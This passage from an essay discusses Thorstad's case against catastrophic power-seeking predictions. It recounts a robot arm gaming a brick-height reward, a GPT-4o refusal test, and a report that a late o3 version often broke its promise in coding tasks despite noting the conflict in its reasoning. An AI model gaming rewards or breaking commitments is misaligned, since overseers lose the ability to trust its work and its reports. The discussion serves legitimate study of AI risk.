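Thorstad (2026) discusses the flipped brick in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, again with different details. In his version, the reward measured the height of the brick's top, and the arm learned to stand the brick upright and let it fall. Thorstad accepts that rewards can be wrong in this way, but he denies that such cases support predictions of catastrophe, because misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents so unconcerned about people that they would accept humanity's permanent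 loss of power to achieve their goals. He observes that most people want money but don't rob banks, because they also care about other things.

He adds that a hand-written reward is a poor model of how people will instruct systems that understand language. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a good reply to the fear that a powerful system would take its instructions absurdly literally.

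Thorstad's test is a weaker reply to the fear that a system would understand an objection and act anyway, because it covered only the model's answers about an imaginary case. The late version of o3 often broke its promise even when its written reasoning mentioned the conflict. Still, breaking a promise in a coding exercise is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity, and none of this evidence shows that training leads from one to the other.
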